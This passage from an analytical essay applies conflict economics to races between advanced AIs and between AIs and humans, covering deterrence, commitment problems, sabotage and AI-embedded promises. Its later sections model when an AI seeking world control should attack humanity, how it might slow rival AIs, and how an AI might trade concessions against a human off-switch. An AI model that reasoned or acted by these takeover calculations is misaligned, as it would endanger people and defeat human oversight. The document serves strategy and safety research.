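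Bostrom's example of a six-month lead suggests the opposite. His leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, when the follower is still three months short of the crossover, and Bostrom thinks that gap is decisive. If the two stages swapped lengths, with the crossover after three months and strong superintelligence nine months later, the leader would still finish in month 12, six months ahead. But the follower would by then be three months past the crossover and mostly improving itself, so by Bostrom's reasoning the contest would be closer. The two cases are identical in the Lag-Attack-Defense model.

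The two disagree because the model treats victory as all or nothing. A finished defence stops any attack, however much stronger the attacker is, so relative capability plays no part. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that their result about take-off no longer holds if victory is a matter of probability. That assumption seems more realistic, because a defence that a weaker AI put together in three days might well fail against a much stronger one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that a country would not become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week early, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities.

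The result also depends on the lag staying fixed, but a faster take-off will often change the lag. When the follower shares most of the leader's ideas, faster progress shortens it. As Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge, more capable AIs would presumably also prepare attacks and defences sooner. So even in their model, the speed of take-off matters indirectly, because it can change the three times that the model treats as given.

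### From a capability ratio to a probability

Economists who study conflict use contest success functions to turn relative strength into a probability. The most common one depends on the ratio $R$ of the leader's strength to the follower's:

$$p = \frac{R^m}{R^m + 1}$$

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls $m$ the mass effect parameter, which sets how reliably greater strength brings victory. If $m$ is close to zero, each side has a roughly even chance of winning, however strong the leader is. As $m$ grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, as in the all-or-nothing case.

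With $m = 1$, each side's chance of victory is proportional to its strength. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes a way to picture this formula, in which each side makes many independent attempts and only its best one counts. If the leader's research labour lets it make 3.2 attempts at a weapon for every one of the follower's, and all attempts are equally promising, the chance that the best one is the leader's is 3.2/4.2, or 76 percent. With $m = 2$, the chance of victory is proportional to strength squared, so the same lead makes victory more likely.

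The table applies both versions to three ratios from the earlier estimates for gradual take-off.

| Capability ratio | A lag that produces it | Chance if strength counts proportionally | Chance if strength counts squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | One month, tenfold growth a year | 55% | 59% |
| 3.2 | Six months, tenfold growth a year | 76% | 91% |
| 32 | Six months, thousandfold growth a year | 97% | 99.9% |

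All three leaders would attack if the threshold were 30 percent. The formula gives the stronger side at least an even chance, so the size of the lead wouldn't matter. The follower might attack too, since at a strength ratio of 1.2 it has a 45 percent chance of winning if strength counts proportionally and 41 percent if it counts squared. Two nearly equal AIs could both prefer war, but only if peace wasted much of what they were fighting over or neither could make the other a decent offer.

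To reach a threshold of 80 percent, the leader must be four times as capable as its rival if strength counts proportionally, or twice as capable if it counts squared. At tenfold growth a year, that requires a lead of about seven months or three and a half months, respectively. At thousandfold growth, it requires about ten weeks or five weeks. The leader in the running example, three months ahead, would accept a deal at the slower rate and attack at the faster one with either exponent. If a unique insight made it 38 times as capable as its rival, its chance of victory would be at least 97 percent.

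These figures assume that neither side has a defensive advantage, but often one does. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula that gives one side's strength extra weight. If the follower's strength counted triple, for example, a leader with a ratio of 3.2 would have a 52 percent chance of victory, down from 76 percent when chances are proportional to strength. A leader with a ratio of 1.2 would have a 29 percent chance, which is below even the lower threshold. The war might also end in a draw. If neither side has a defensive advantage and a draw has the same weight as the follower's strength, the leader with a ratio of 3.2 has a 62 percent chance of outright victory.

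Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the chance of victory depends on the difference between the two sides' forces, $M_1$ and $M_2$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(M_1 - M_2)}}$$

He thought the difference formula was better suited to conflicts where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor or the winner gets tired, and the ratio formula to something like an ideal battlefield. If $k$ is 0.04, the difference formula gives the larger side a 58 percent chance of victory when forces are 18 against 10, and 96 percent when they are 180 against 100. The ratio formula with $m = 1$ gives 64 percent in both cases. If the chance of victory depends on the difference in forces, a leader's chances improve during take-off even when the ratio stays the same.

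The difference formula also allows for surrender, because a side that commits no forces still keeps something. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a side that values the prize a quarter as much as its opponent does best by not fighting, and keeps about 7 percent. Ewerhart also mentions that accounts of military practice suggest extra troops bring increasing returns until a side matches its enemy and diminishing returns afterwards, which fits the difference formula but not the ratio formula. However, AI capability has no natural unit, and a difference means little without one, so the ratio is easier to work with here.

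There is little evidence for choosing between these formulas. Jia and Skaperdas found only a few attempts to estimate them from real fighting. The main dataset on individual battles covers 1600 to 1989, and most of those battles lasted no more than a day. Any exponent for a war between AIs is therefore a guess, and at a ratio of 3.2 the choice of exponent determines whether the leader's chance of victory clears the 80 percent threshold.

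### Hacking, hardware and electricity

The formulas use research labour as a stand-in for fighting strength. How well that labour converts into strength depends on the kind of attack, and the conversion is probably most direct for hacking.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research by Garfinkel and Dafoe suggesting that hacking favours the attacker when both sides invest little and may favour the defender when both invest a lot. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find. If each side finds one, there is a 99 percent chance that they find different ones and the attack works. If the defender has fixed 90 flaws and the attacker finds ten at random, the attack works 67 percent of the time. If the defender has fixed 99, it works 10 percent of the time. Most of the defender's benefit comes from fixing the last few flaws.

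This assumes that both sides' AIs can find the same flaws. That is plausible in a gradual take-off, because a follower's AI a few months behind could fix many of the flaws the leader's AI would look for. A leader with a unique insight might find kinds of flaw that the follower's AI cannot recognise, and then fixing more of the familiar ones would not help the follower.

Other attacks require building hardware. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten, even without better robots, because aerospace work is mostly desk work. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 percent.

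Automating all of that would cut total costs only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks much of the production cost is engineering, testing and paperwork too. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over 100,000 dollars although its parts may cost a few thousand. Even so, a tenfold saving looks like the optimistic end of the range, and lower costs would not necessarily make the equipment ready sooner.

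The leader's supplies are another weakness, since an AI in a human-owned data centre could defeat another AI and then lose its electricity. If it had a 97 percent chance of beating its rival but only a 50 percent chance of keeping its computers running afterwards, its chance of doing both would be 48.5 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not think their model suits a war between an AI and humanity. Humans have no take-off or lag to enter into it, and disempowering them would probably be much more like a conventional war than a cyberattack.

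### Nuclear weapons as a limit on a lead

The threat of nuclear retaliation makes a failed attack far worse, which raises the attack threshold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theoretic paper on the AI race, gives a formula for how much a first strike must be worth before it pays. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the minimum value of victory is

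$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, $D$ is the damage from retaliation and $I$ is a fixed cost. If $D$ is 1,000 and $I$ is zero, victory must be worth 53 when the strike is 95 percent likely to work, and 1,000 when it is 50 percent likely to.

The chance of victory needed to justify an attack also rises as the consequences of failure get worse. Suppose again that victory is worth 100 and cooperation 30. If a failed attack is worth −900, the threshold is 93 percent, too high for the leader with a 3.2-fold advantage. If it is worth −9,900, the threshold is 99.3 percent, and even the leader with a 32-fold advantage should cooperate if the chance of victory is proportional to strength.

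The paper then argues that the AI race has no such restraint, because the first country with an obedient AI of human-level generality or better would dominate its rivals completely. This assumes that advanced AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent, which is the point in dispute.

Deterrence also depends on what the attacker values. An AI might not care about cities, but a nuclear war would probably destroy data centres, chip factories and power stations that it needs.

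In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways an attacker could escape retaliation: destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They expect AI to help with each but doubt that it will make any of them reliable enough to overcome deterrence.

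Finding submarines is hard because radar hardly penetrates seawater and modern submarines are very quiet. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the other side could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every one. Countries can hide mobile launchers with netting over roads, or drive them faster. Missile defence has less than half an hour to tell warheads from cheap decoys. Perry World House's survey, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may help the side that is hiding by making deception more effective.

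The attacker needs all of this to work together. If it has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, its chance of destroying all 110 is only 33 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need about a 99.99 percent chance against each. These numbers are again illustrative.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most likely way for AI to weaken a deterrent, and also the hardest to judge, because nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. An attacker could not test its malware on the real launch network without risking discovery. Cutting off the launch order would not necessarily prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union had a system designed to retaliate automatically.

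Experts disagree about how close to perfect a first strike must be. Most academic specialists think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. An attacker that accepts the second view does not need an AI that can make its first strike as close to perfect.

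Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. At present a missile might cost $1 million and the interceptor to stop it $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the enemy's costs stayed the same, the enemy would lose by building more missiles. The leader could then afford radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral taboo against it.

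*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and that the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

Pimpale's argument works best for a leader that keeps a large advantage for years. Radar detects submarine wakes only under certain conditions, and the laser satellites that might find a stationary submarine need clear weather. Rivals would also see the satellites and interceptors going up. They could respond by adding launchers, raising their alert level, or sabotaging the leader's AI before the gap grew too large.

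In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or discontinuous jump in military capability and undermined the enemy's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If the improvement is gradual, they expect other states to develop their own systems and keep up.

A rapid jump could happen too fast for these responses, because nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new Columbia-class submarines. Formal construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. In a thought experiment from OpenAI, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve submarines had first deployed,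 the technology would have advanced as far as it would in a century at the old pace.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that such a jump could create dangerous windows of vulnerability. The risk is greatest if AI lets a state get more out of intelligence it already collects, since rivals might not notice. But governments would still need time to test the new methods and decide whether to trust them. An AI acting for itself might avoid the political delays but, like a government, could not rehearse the strike.

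*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports a forthcoming analysis by Coates that defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state can reach this position only if the expected harm from retaliation falls below a level it would find disastrous, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Coates concludes that powerful AI alone would probably not be enough. For a lead of a few months, this conclusion seems more likely right than wrong, but it is a judgment about technologies that do not exist yet.

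Even if a rival's nuclear deterrent were secure, the leader would have a lot of power. Goldstein and Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A country with far better AI could win wars of this kind and still not dare to invade a nuclear rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "subnuclear dominance" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), and contrast it with a "strategic monopoly", in which one state can overcome every deterrent. Subnuclear dominance is an example of a weakly decisive lead.

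The leader with a unique insight and only four months to use it could not put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit in time. To defeat a nuclear-armed state, it would have to risk everything on hacking and intelligence methods that it had never tried on the real target. It would face no nuclear deterrent from another company's AI in the same country, only whatever its own government could do to stop it.

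## Testing whether a deal survives a shift in power

A leader that cannot win without unacceptable losses today might be able to in six months. So before accepting a deal, a follower has to consider whether the leader will keep the deal once it no longer needs to. If not, the follower may do better by attacking at once, even though both sides would prefer the deal to a war. This commitment problem can lead to war even when both sides know each other's strength exactly.

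### How fast is too fast

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when a deal fails to survive a shift in power. In his model, two sides divide a stream of benefits, one period at a time. Either side can go to war in any period, which settles the division for good but destroys some of the benefits. Neither can commit to a future division.

Suppose the leader is getting stronger. To prevent an attack, it must offer the follower at least as much as the follower expects from war. It can give up everything from the current period, but its promises about later periods are credible only if they leave it with at least as much as it could then win by fighting. Otherwise, it would break them. If the most it can credibly offer in total is worth less than the follower expects from war, the follower attacks.

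Let $M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ be what the leader and the follower could each secure by fighting at time $t$, $B$ the value of the whole stream, and $\delta$ the value of a benefit one period away relative to the same benefit now. Bargaining breaks down when

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

The left side is the growth in what the leader could get by fighting. The right side is what the two parties save by avoiding war, which is the whole stream minus what they would together get from fighting.

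Suppose the whole stream is worth 1, the leader can hand over only a tenth of it before power shifts, and each side loses a tenth of whatever is still at stake if they go to war. The follower now has a 0.4 chance of victory, so attacking is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.30 to it. If its chance will fall to 0.05, its losses from a later war would exceed its expected winnings, so a leader that bargains hard can refuse it anything further. Waiting is then worth at most the 0.10 it received in advance, so it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.35, a later war would be worth 0.9 × (0.35 − 0.1) = 0.225 to it, and the leader has to offer that much to avoid one. Waiting is then worth 0.10 + 0.225 = 0.325, so the follower does not attack.

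A more generous leader could offer more, up to the point where it would rather fight.

| Follower's chance after the shift | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting if the leader bargains hard | Value of waiting if the leader is as generous as it can credibly be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.505 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.235 |

Powell's condition assumes the generous leader. If the follower's chance of winning falls to 0.05, the leader's value of war rises from 0.5 to 0.765. This increase of 0.265 is more than the 0.2 that peace saves, so no credible offer can prevent war. If the follower's chance falls to 0.20, the outcome depends on how the follower expects the leader to bargain after the shift.

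The amount the leader can hand over in advance depends on how patient the two sides are. If each year counts 10 percent less than the one before, the first year provides a tenth of the total. If the shift then took about three and a half years to arrive, the leader could hand over 0.30 of the total beforehand, and the follower would need no promises. But if each year counted only 1 percent less, handing over that much would take about 35 years, and few people expect a take-off to last that long. AIs that care about the distant future are therefore harder to compensate in advance. Splitting the shift into many small steps doesn't help if all the steps come within a year.

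For very patient sides, Powell's condition becomes simpler. If war destroys a fraction $d$ of everything and the leader's chance of victory is about to rise by $\Delta$, the follower attacks when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power a deal can survive. If war would destroy a tenth of everything, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause one. If it would destroy a fifth, the shift must exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

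An advantage to striking first has the same effect as a shift in power, because a side that stops to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike. If striking first raises a side's chance of victory by $f$ and being struck first lowers it by $f$, war breaks out between patient sides when $2f(1-d) > d$. With a fifth of everything at risk ($d = 0.2$), war breaks out if $f$ is more than 12.5 percentage points. An AI that knows of an unrepaired flaw in its rival's systems might well have an advantage that large, and would lose it when the rival found the flaw.

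Powell also describes how the cost of guarding against a rival forever can be a motive for attack, even without a shift in power. In 1953 Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A leading AI that had to watch every computer its rival might use could reason the same way.

### Who attacks first in each kind of take-off

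In the running example, the leader is three months ahead. Suppose the chance of victory is proportional to strength and both sides are very patient. In a gradual take-off that speeds up from tenfold to thousandfold growth a year, the follower's chance falls from 36 to 15 percent. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, this 21-point drop is below the 25-point limit, and a deal can hold. If the leader instead finds a tenfold idea, the follower's chance falls at once from 36 to 5 percent. This 31-point drop is over the limit, so the follower should attack if it learns in time that the idea is about to work. If war would destroy only a tenth of everything, both drops are large enough to cause a preventive attack.

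A slow rise gives the follower other options. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an accommodation. A follower with two years could buy chips, repair its defences or copy the leader's methods. It could also renegotiate every few months and ask for chips instead of money, so that its chance of victory falls less.

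A sudden or hidden breakthrough gives the follower none of these options and no time to attack. By the time the follower finds out, its chance of winning is already 5 percent, and it can only accept whatever the leader offers.

But the leader's own advantage may be about to shrink. In the earlier example, its 38-fold advantage dropped to 3.8-fold once the follower copied its idea. That would cut its chance of victory from 97 to 79 percent, so now the leader has reason for a preventive attack. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, this 18-point drop is too small to cause an attack, but if war would destroy only a tenth, the drop is large enough. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise find that states are more likely to fight a preventive war to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival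 from getting one, though they consider the probability of war low in absolute terms.

Take-offs of intermediate speed may be the most dangerous, and Oscar Delaney of IAPS gives the main reason to think so. China may not see a very fast take-off coming, while a very slow one may never give the United States a decisive advantage. A take-off lasting months to years probably gives China both a reason to act and time to do it.

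This is convincing for attacks by a follower that can see what the leader is doing. But a follower that expects to see nothing may act early on suspicion, so secrecy can bring an attack forward instead of preventing it. Suppose, in the two-period example, that the follower's chance of winning will probably fall from 0.4 to 0.35 but that a secret breakthrough might cut it to 0.05. The follower should attack a leader that bargains hard if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above about 11 percent, but it should attack the most generous leader only if it puts that chance above 76 percent.

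*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether speed makes this worse. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before human-level AI, in which states misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, because a fast race in secret would combine a large shift in power with the suspicion she worries about.

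The claim about intermediate cases also leaves out attacks by the leader. Such attacks become more attractive as the lead grows and the follower has less time to respond, so they are most likely in the sudden cases that the claim treats as safe. A short take-off may have fewer preventive wars because the leader has already won.

### Concessions that make the other side stronger

Goldstein applies the theory of power shifts to humans and AIs. Humans are the declining side, because AIs improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities abruptly, and may eventually improve themselves. Humans might attack while they still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The AIs might anticipate this and attack first. Goldstein thinks abrupt gains are among the most dangerous. He also draws on research suggesting that a declining side has less to fear from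 a rival that is unlikely to overtake it, or that is content with the present arrangement because it profits from trade.

Some things humans and AIs would bargain over are themselves sources of power. An AI might want the right to improve itself, and humans might want a working off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would make the AI somewhat stronger and let it demand more later.

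This seems too pessimistic. Powell describes a result of Fearon's, that bargaining over a source of power need not lead to war if small concessions shift the balance only slightly. The rising side takes a little more each time, but never so much that its rival would rather fight. In Powell's version, war requires a single concession that shifts the balance by at least $d/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the fraction of everything that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Humans could therefore let an AI improve itself in small steps without starting a war, as long as no step produced an abrupt jump in its power. They might still lose most of what they have through a series of concessions that each seemed acceptable.

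Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption that AIs will not bargain by arguing that the follower has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would accept them and still gain by attacking. They add that if the leader's chance of victory stays the same or grows over time, any concession it extracts only increases its incentive to attack.

The argument works if the leader's chance of victory grows, but not if it stays the same. In the earlier bargaining example, a leader with a 90 percent chance did better to accept 0.85 of the total than to fight a war worth 0.8. But if the conceded resources raised its chance to 97 percent, war would be worth 0.87, and the leader would attack. A follower should therefore prefer to concede things that don't help the leader fight, such as claims on resources that neither side will be able to reach for a long time.

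Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make exceptions for AIs with a built-in drive to keep bargains and for cases with very large gains from trade. The scenario they fear is still plausible. In one story from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, rivals discover that a state is close to a decisive advantage. The state makes token concessions, and the rivals hold back from major sabotage because they underestimate the danger. The state uses the extra months to secure its advantage.

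### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A follower might be able to prevent the shift, and then it would not need the leader's promise. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another's bids for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage them. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would have reason to intervene because they would fear both a rival that kept control of a superintelligent AI and one that lost control of it.

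The sabotage could start with spying and covert damage, for example by insiders who tamper with training data. If this failed, a state could openly hack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, this threat already exists because attackers have the advantage. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long.

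Keeping the arrangement stable requires more work. The paper recommends that states

- agree on what each level of sabotage means, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war;
- build large data centres far from cities;
- refrain from fortifying them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences;
- allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

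Delaney breaks the argument into three premises: China expects that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless, China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He puts the first at about 70 percent, the second at 60 percent if the first holds, and the third at 60 percent if the first two hold. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold.

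Fearon's contribution to the volume by Kreps and colleagues mainly challenges the first premise. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, he doubts that advanced AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. A country facing excellent missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance. North Korea is quite secure against invasion even though its economy is tiny compared with America's. If he is right, getting advanced AI first does not justify a preventive attack. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government could attack because it wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

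The second premise has a timing problem. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, so a leader could add computing power gradually without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter, and that a rival could start with small attacks to show where its limits are. This helps only if the rival has time to escalate. The leader might also decide that China is bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" with little follow-through.

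Goldstein's work suggests that a war between humans and AIs may also be hard to limit. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, observed that enemies keep wars limited by respecting conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. These usually work because both sides have something similar to lose. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs may lack such boundaries, because AIs may have no cities or civilians and may run in data centres inside human cities. MAIM's levels of sabotage are meant to create boundaries between states, but an AI acting for itself might not recognise them.

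MAIM looks most useful in a visible take-off that depends on enormous data centres, and least useful against a unique insight that needs little extra computing power, because spies would have to find the idea before anyone could sabotage the project. Another drawback is that if a state wants rivals to be able to check on its AI and disable it without missiles, it has a reason to leave its computer security imperfect, which makes theft easier for everyone else.

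Two other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing them with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever is winning the race. In Powell's terms, resilience limits how far the follower's chance of victory can fall.

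### Slowing the shift, and proving it

The remedy that follows most directly from the theory is to slow the shift in power. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and stopping AIs from improving other AIs. A cap works only if it binds every project that could overtake the rest. Because the cap is also a promise that a leader might break, each side has to be able to detect a breach while it can still respond.

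According to Patell and Guest, for an outside government to be sure that an American AI could not help destroy its state, it would have to verify that the AI systems it can see are unable or unwilling to help, and that the United States has no others. Secret data centres make it hard to rule out hidden systems, so inspectors might need to track large amounts of computing power across the country. It is also hard to verify that the visible systems would not help, because anyone with an AI's weights can easily undo training that makes it refuse requests. An AI might also invent a technology for peaceful purposes that its owners later use in an attack.

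Some proposed tools would limit how much inspectors learn. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests AI inspectors that examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complies. Another idea is to build limits into the chips themselves, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology may need several more years of development. Even imperfect methods could help. In the example with a possible secret breakthrough, they would need to bring the follower's estimate below 11 percent, or below 76 percent if the follower trusted the leader to be generous.

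### Showing restraint before having the power to abandon it

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it became able to. Spending money to show goodwill does not help much, because an aggressive state gains more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does and would be at least as willing to pay. A public promise is somewhat better, because breaking it harms a state's reputation. But a state that dominates the world may no longer care about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

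Intentions can also change. A new government may not share its predecessor's, and even the same officials may behave differently once they have overwhelming power. Retraining an AI or replacing it with a newer model could have the same effect.

A deposit gives the leader a material reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Suppose the leader in the two-period example has promised the follower 0.30 and handed over 0.10 before power shifts. Breaking the promise would let it keep the other 0.20, a fifth of everything, so the deposit has to be worth more than that. A deposit that seems huge today might be trivial after a take-off. The leader might also take it back by force unless the host could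 destroy it quickly.

Another suggestion is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. This would limit what the leader could do even if its intentions changed. Rivals would still need proof that the restriction worked and that the leader had no unrestricted weapons.

Patell and Guest point out that complete reassurance may not be necessary. A follower may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect it to be temporary. Suppose the follower would receive 0.40 in total if the leader kept its promise and 0.10 if it did not. Since attacking is worth 0.30, the follower should wait if it thinks the leader is at least two-thirds likely to keep its word. Partial measures could make the follower that confident, though probably not if everyone expects the leader to have complete dominance within months.

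### Promises built into an AI

Two AIs could try to remove the problem by building a common successor and giving it their resources. If its goals gave fixed weights to theirs, later growth would no longer favour either side. In the two-period example, the follower could get 0.30 by attacking and the leader could get 0.50, so both would gain from a successor that gave the follower's goals a weight between 0.30 and 0.50.

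Each side would have to check how the successor was trained and make sure that the other had not kept a spare copy of itself or held back chips. The handover would also have to be simultaneous or gradual, because whoever disarmed first would be vulnerable. And the successor would have to pass on the agreed weights when it built its own replacement. Patell and Guest discuss this last problem for AIs that refuse to help attack other states. An AI could refuse to work on any successor without the same guarantee, but they expect this to be extremely hard to engineer. It would also be dangerous if the original goals were wrong, because humans might be unable to correct them.

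Less drastically, each AI could keep its own goals but commit itself to a rule. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that one player can solve a prisoner's dilemma by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. In Salib and Goldstein's version, if an AI could bind itself to attack only if the humans did, the humans would choose peace, which gives them 3,000, over war, which gives them 1,000. They would also have to believe the AI, which means knowing that the rule controls its behaviour and that nobody will change it.

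Software seems better suited than a government to proving that it will keep a deal after power shifts, because a rival could in principle inspect exactly what will make the decision. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to tell whether it will keep a promise. Even with much better tools, inspection could expose a leader's unique insight, as it could when the leader tries to prove its strength. The leader would need an inspector that both sides trusted to confirm the promise and reveal nothing else. In a gradual take-off, the leader would have less to hide.

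## Adding more than two AIs

A deal between two AIs can fail because of a third, which might attack them both, ally with one against the other, or overtake them while they keep their promises. This is a serious possibility, since at least three American companies had models near the frontier in late 2026. Each extra rival lowers the leader's chance of beating everyone, but the prospect of more rivals gives the leader a reason to attack before they arrive.

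### Waiting while rivals multiply

A simple model from the debate on AI risk describes this dilemma. An AI that wants the whole world has to defeat humanity and then every other AI with the same ambition. Its chance of defeating humanity, $P$, grows as it gathers knowledge and resources. The number of competing AIs, $N$, counting itself, grows too. If each is equally likely to win the final war, the AI's overall chance at time $t$ is

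$$S(t) = \frac{P(t)}{N(t)}$$

$N$ is an effective number of AIs. A newcomer counts as more than one if newer AIs tend to be stronger, and as less than one if a head start matters more.

Suppose that $P$ starts at 1 percent and doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, while $N$ starts at one and grows by half every year. The last column of the table swaps the two growth rates.

| Year | Chance of defeating humanity | Competing AIs | Overall chance | Overall chance with the rates swapped |
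|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

With the original rates, the AI should wait six years and eight months, when victory over humanity becomes certain and its overall chance of winning peaks at about 7 percent. After that, waiting only adds rivals, and its chance falls by a third each year.

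With the rates swapped, the overall chance never rises above its initial 1 percent, so the best time to attack is immediately. This result depends only on the growth rates, so it would also hold if the AI started at 10 percent or 0.001 percent. The AIs that improve slowest therefore have the most reason to make hopeless attacks. If many AIs were in this position, a series of failed attacks would give people plenty of warning.

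An AI in a hurry may also prefer a riskier plan. If a plan had a 50 percent chance of defeating humanity but was ready after three years, the AI would be one of about 3.4 competitors. Its overall chance of success would be 15 percent, twice what it would be if the AI waited for a plan that was certain to work.

Another option is to slow the arrival of rivals. Suppose that in the swapped case the AI spends three years on this, which halves its own chance of defeating humanity but cuts the growth in rivals from 100 to 20 percent a year. Its overall chance eventually reaches 2 percent, double what an immediate attack offers. If the work takes six years instead, the chance never gets back above about 0.4 percent, and the AI would have done better to attack at the start. Some ways of holding rivals back are ordinary. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* mentions that big companies lobby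 for regulations that keep newcomers out, and that a known leader attracts talent and investment more easily.

An AI's rivals can include later models from its own developer. If the next version has different goals, the current version loses even though the developer keeps its lead. Companies now replace their best models every few months, so $N$ could grow quickly for an AI that cared about its own goals.

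How fast $N$ grows otherwise depends mostly on what it costs to build a competitive AI. If that takes an enormous data centre, there will be few newcomers. Wu considers the opposite case, in which a powerful AI needs only a few basic principles and small teams can build their own. Some might work in secret, and a leader cannot disable a rival it doesn't know about. A unique insight could also let small teams compete once it leaked, so the leader would have almost no competitors for a few months and then many.

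During those few months, $P$ might rise steeply while $N$ stayed nearly constant, so the leader would do best to wait briefly and then attack. In a gradual take-off, $P$ and $N$ are harder to separate, because the advances that make one AI more dangerous also help its competitors and the people defending against it.

### Can only one goal win?

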